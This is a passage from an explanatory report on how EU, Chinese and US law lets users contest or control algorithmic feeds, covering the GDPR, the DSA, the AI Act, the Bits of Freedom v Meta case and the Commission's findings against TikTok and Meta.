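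Article 20 gives people at least six months to complain to the platform about such a decision. Complaining is free, and the platform can't rely on software alone to decide the complaint. Under Article 21, people can then take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision doesn't bind the platform. People who reported a post can also use both articles if they disagree with the platform's response, so the viewer can appeal if she reports a clip as illegal and the platform leaves it up. She can't use either article to complain that a lawful clip ranks too high.

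### Personal data and trade secrets

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month. This includes much of the data behind an ordinary recommendation, such as a viewer's watch history and the interests the operator has linked to her account. Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected. If her nephew played clips on her account, the record that they played there is accurate, so she would have to dispute the interest the system inferred from them.

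Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest to the kind of contestability that researchers have developed for loans. It restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or "similarly significant" effects on a person. If a company relies on a contract or the person's consent to make such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", at least for decisions covered by Article 22.

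A feed is automated enough for Article 22, but a single recommendation rarely has the significant effect that the article also requires. In their guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities say that most targeted advertising has no such effect, but that it may if it is very intrusive or exploits a known vulnerability. By that reasoning, an evening of angry clips would not qualify, but months of weight-loss videos shown to someone recovering from an eating disorder might. That person would still have to persuade a court to treat hundreds of small rankings as one decision.

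The leading case on what a company must explain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the EU Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment rated her as a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. The court suggested that the company could give a counterfactual explanation, telling her how far different data would have changed the result. The words "actually applied" mean that this explanation must be faithful to the procedure used.

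The ruling also limits when companies can refuse access by citing trade secrets. Austrian law generally allowed a company to refuse if disclosure would endanger a trade secret, but the court held that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

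If a feed ever met the test of significance, its operator could not refuse an explanation just by calling the reply weight a secret. An official could examine the weight of 10 and let the viewer learn only that the clip would have come second without her two October replies. The DSA also treats regulators and the public differently. The Commission can order the largest platforms to explain their algorithms, under a duty of confidentiality, while users get only the general description in the terms and conditions.

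In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to both GDPR articles in its Digital Omnibus package. Companies could refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data, and a reworded Article 22 would state more clearly when automated decisions are allowed. The change to access requests could affect feed research like the TikTok audit for which Mosnar and colleagues requested data on their test accounts.

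### Why the AI Act seldom helps

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of some individual decisions. It applies only when an organisation bases a decision on one of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the act. The list covers uses such as hiring, school admissions, credit scoring and policing. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

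Entertainment and social media feeds are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk systems. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of very large social media platforms, but the final act left them out. Systems that target job advertisements are on the list, so a person might have a claim if one kept a vacancy from her and she could show that this affected her significantly. The list also includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but a feed that changes someone's political views as a side effect of ranking by engagement was not built for that purpose. The Digital Omnibus proposed delaying the act's high-risk rules, but a delay would not bring ordinary feeds within Article 86.

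### Bits of Freedom v Meta

A Dutch court issued the first order about the design of feed controls under the DSA. Meta offered Facebook and Instagram users a feed without profiling, as Article 38 requires, but hid it behind a logo, according to EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*. People who chose this feed lost direct access to some features, such as private messages, and the personalised feed came back whenever they reopened the app. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other organisations complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. After talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order before the Dutch election of 29 October.

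The court ruled on 2 October 2025 that Meta had breached Articles 27 and 38. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court reasoned that a user who moves from one part of the app to another has not deliberately chosen to return to profiling, and that making her choose again each time causes "choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy". The court also considered this contrary to Article 25. It gave Meta two weeks to make users' choices permanent and the option easy to find, or face a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

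According to PYMNTS, Bits of Freedom made six requests, including that Meta publish the relative importance of its ranking parameters. The court granted only the orders on permanence and access, so the case improved users' choice of feed but did not make Meta reveal any weights.

Meta argued that the changes would take six to twelve months. On 28 October, the day before the election, the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, although about 4 per cent of users would have to wait until mid-March. The case had been brought as an urgent procedure because of the election, but it produced nothing voters could use in time.

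In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders on 10 March 2026 and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, though Bits of Freedom had wanted €100 million. The court rejected its complaint that iPhone users would struggle to find the other feed through a small downward arrow beside "For You", because people commonly recognise the symbol as a menu. The court did not consider the features that users lose by switching feeds, because Bits of Freedom had made no claim about them.

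By then Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it broke the law, but it said it still disagreed and would contest the finding in full proceedings. By May it had also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The orders are provisional and bind Meta only in the Netherlands, although the DSA applies throughout the EU. Fabbri notes that the Commission has published no guidance on how platforms should make the choice accessible.

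Enforcing the orders has also taken effort. In Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), policy adviser Rejo Zenger writes that the group had never used Meta's platforms as much as in recent months, just to check whether the company was obeying the court.

### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

The DSA also gives the largest platforms duties that apply whether or not a user complains. Article 34 requires them to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing from the design of their recommender systems. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks. The Commission relied on these duties in three sets of preliminary findings in 2026, and in each it criticised tools that the companies give to users.

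The European Commission published the first preliminary finding in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) and the second in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). The third concerns what the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* calls the "rabbit hole effect", in which watching videos on a harmful theme brings more and more of them. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the details from the press release.

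| Preliminary finding | What the Commission says about user tools | Changes it wants |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, addictive design, 6 February 2026 | Screen-time tools are easy to dismiss, and parental controls take time and skill | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks, adapt the recommender system |
| Instagram and Facebook, addictive design, 10 July 2026 | Time-management tools are easy to dismiss, and parental controls take expertise and effort | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make recommendations less engagement-oriented |
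| TikTok, rabbit holes, 6 November 2026 | "Not interested" may not change the feed enough, because viewing time takes priority | Rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time, make controls easier to find, test the algorithm regularly |

None of these is a decision that a company has broken the law. Before the Commission adopts such a decision, the companies can inspect the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators. It can then impose a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, but that decision concerned paid verification badges, an advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not the feed.

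TikTok rejects both sets of findings in the table. It called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November it called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (reported in Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). Meta also has the right to reply to the July findings.

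The November case deals most directly with user controls. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that, according to officials, refreshing the feed helps only briefly and "not interested" stops working after a while. This seems to conflict with the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, in which the button worked well for accounts that used it consistently. But some of those accounts relapsed once they went back to watching their topic, which is closer to what the Commission describes. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos, all lawful and within TikTok's own rules, with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They keep their test methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, which also makes it hard for outsiders to compare the two results.

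Giving explicit preferences more weight would help with the viewer's complaint, but removing viewing time from the ranking might not, at least on a service that ranks like the invented example. Without the predicted chance of a full viewing, the angry clip scores 0.45, the friend's post 0.40 and the lecture 0.20. The order stays the same and the lecture falls further behind, because the clip ranks first on the weight given to replies. The regular testing that the Commission demands would catch this failure if it measured what people see instead of checking that the operator had removed a signal.

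### China and the United States

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, give users more specific rights on paper. Operators must publish the basic principles and main workings of their systems. They must offer either recommendations that do not target a user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn off algorithmic recommendation, which must take effect at once. Users can select or delete the tags about their personal characteristics that the system uses to make recommendations, so the viewer could remove "political clips" and keep "history". Operators must also provide channels for complaints and give an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on a user's rights or interests.

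The right to delete tags under China's rules covers ordinary recommendations, and the DSA has no equivalent. But the Chinese rules also require operators to uphold "mainstream values" and promote "positive energy". Users therefore gain some power over the operator's commercial choices but none over the government's influence on what the feed promotes.

American states have concentrated on children. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, passed in 2024, prohibits services from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Broadly, this means a feed that selects or ranks posts using information about the user or their device. The law exempts some content that users request, such as posts by a particular author. It thus allows a service to act on certain preferences that minors state, while restricting its use of preferences inferred from their behavior.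 New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, takes much the same approach.

Both laws affect ordinary recommendations more directly than Article 38 does, because the restriction applies unless a parent lifts it. But they give children no right to an explanation or an appeal, and they do not protect adults.

The main legal obstacle in the United States is freedom of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content rules as protected expression, but left open whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. NetChoice, a trade association, also challenged the California law, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court mostly refused to block it. The court held that whether a feed is expressive depends on facts about each service, and that an association could not litigate these on behalf of all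 its members. It did block a provision on hiding the number of likes. Meta, Google and TikTok brought their own challenges that November. Under the California statute, services must take steps to establish users' ages from 1 January 2027. New York's attorney general proposed rules in September 2025, and the state's restrictions start 180 days after she issues the final version.

Lawsuits over harm have also changed products without creating any rights for users. Visser (2026) reports in *Meta treft miljardenschikking in zaak over verslavende apps* that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay American states up to $16.68 billion to settle claims that Facebook and Instagram are addictive for young people. The company will also introduce usage limits and stricter blocks at night.

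### Who has to do the work

Individual rights help only the people who use them. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of digital rights groups, makes this objection to the proposed Digital Fairness Act in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026). She points out that the Act would mostly deal with features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks by letting users turn them off. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default, but rejected the idea, partly out of concern for business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie notices, which companies made so tiresome that people blamed the privacy rules.

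She also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58 per cent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred features that people have to turn on themselves. That figure leaves out everyone who opposed action, so it can't show what the public as a whole wants. Her argument has stronger support in the Commission's conclusion that Meta's parental controls work only for parents with the expertise, time and determination to understand them. The same would be true of many feed settings.

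Duties on operators avoid this problem, and they can address harms that no user could discover. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, of the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after TikTok showed him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to the review, he was in a control group of about 10 per cent of users from whom the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A right to choose settings would not have helped him leave an experiment he didn't know about, but a regulator with access to internal records could have found it.

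A duty to assess risk leaves the first assessment to the operator. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's 2025 report, in which the company gives a single set of ratings to a category of "Online Engagement Risks" and rates the risk "Medium" after safeguards. One basis for that rating is the number of videos removed for breaking rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But TikTok's main safeguard against rabbit holes spaces out videos that break no rules, so removals can't show whether it works. TikTok also doesn't state in the report how much repetition it tolerates, and it measures user tools by how many people adopt them instead of by their effect.

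The duties are also vague. In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Julian Morgan argues that a company could not have worked out from Articles 34 and 35 that it must turn off autoplay by default, and that courts may refuse to uphold a fine for failing to do so. The Commission could issue guidelines first, as it did on the protection of minors, but has issued none on addictive design. Morgan accepts that the harm is serious but objects to punishing companies under a standard that nobody has spelled out.

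Enforcement is slow too. The decision against X came about 17 months after the preliminary findings. At that pace, TikTok would receive a decision on rabbit holes in about April 2028, and appeals could add years. The Dutch order took effect in three months, but it applied a more precise rule to a much narrower question.

The duties are also limited by their purpose, which is to address systemic risks. The viewer is tired of shouting and would like more history, which is hardly a systemic risk. If regulators required every feed to contain fewer heated political clips, they would override people who enjoy them and raise a serious free-expression problem. The viewer needs a right to choose for herself, whereas a teenager whose feed fills with weight-loss videos needs protection that works even if she never opens the settings.

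The effort needed to use a right also depends on its design. Before the Dutch order, Instagram users who wanted a feed without profiling had to choose it every time they opened the app. Now users in the Netherlands only have to choose it once. Bits of Freedom sued on behalf of everyone, so individual users didn't have to. The personalised feed is still the default, though, so the order doesn't help people who never look for the alternative.

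The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would change the recommendations children get by default. According to Martin, it would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Much would depend on the word "solely", because an operator could add a child's stated interests to the ranking score with a weight so small that they almost never changed the order. Only someone able to inspect or test that weight would notice.
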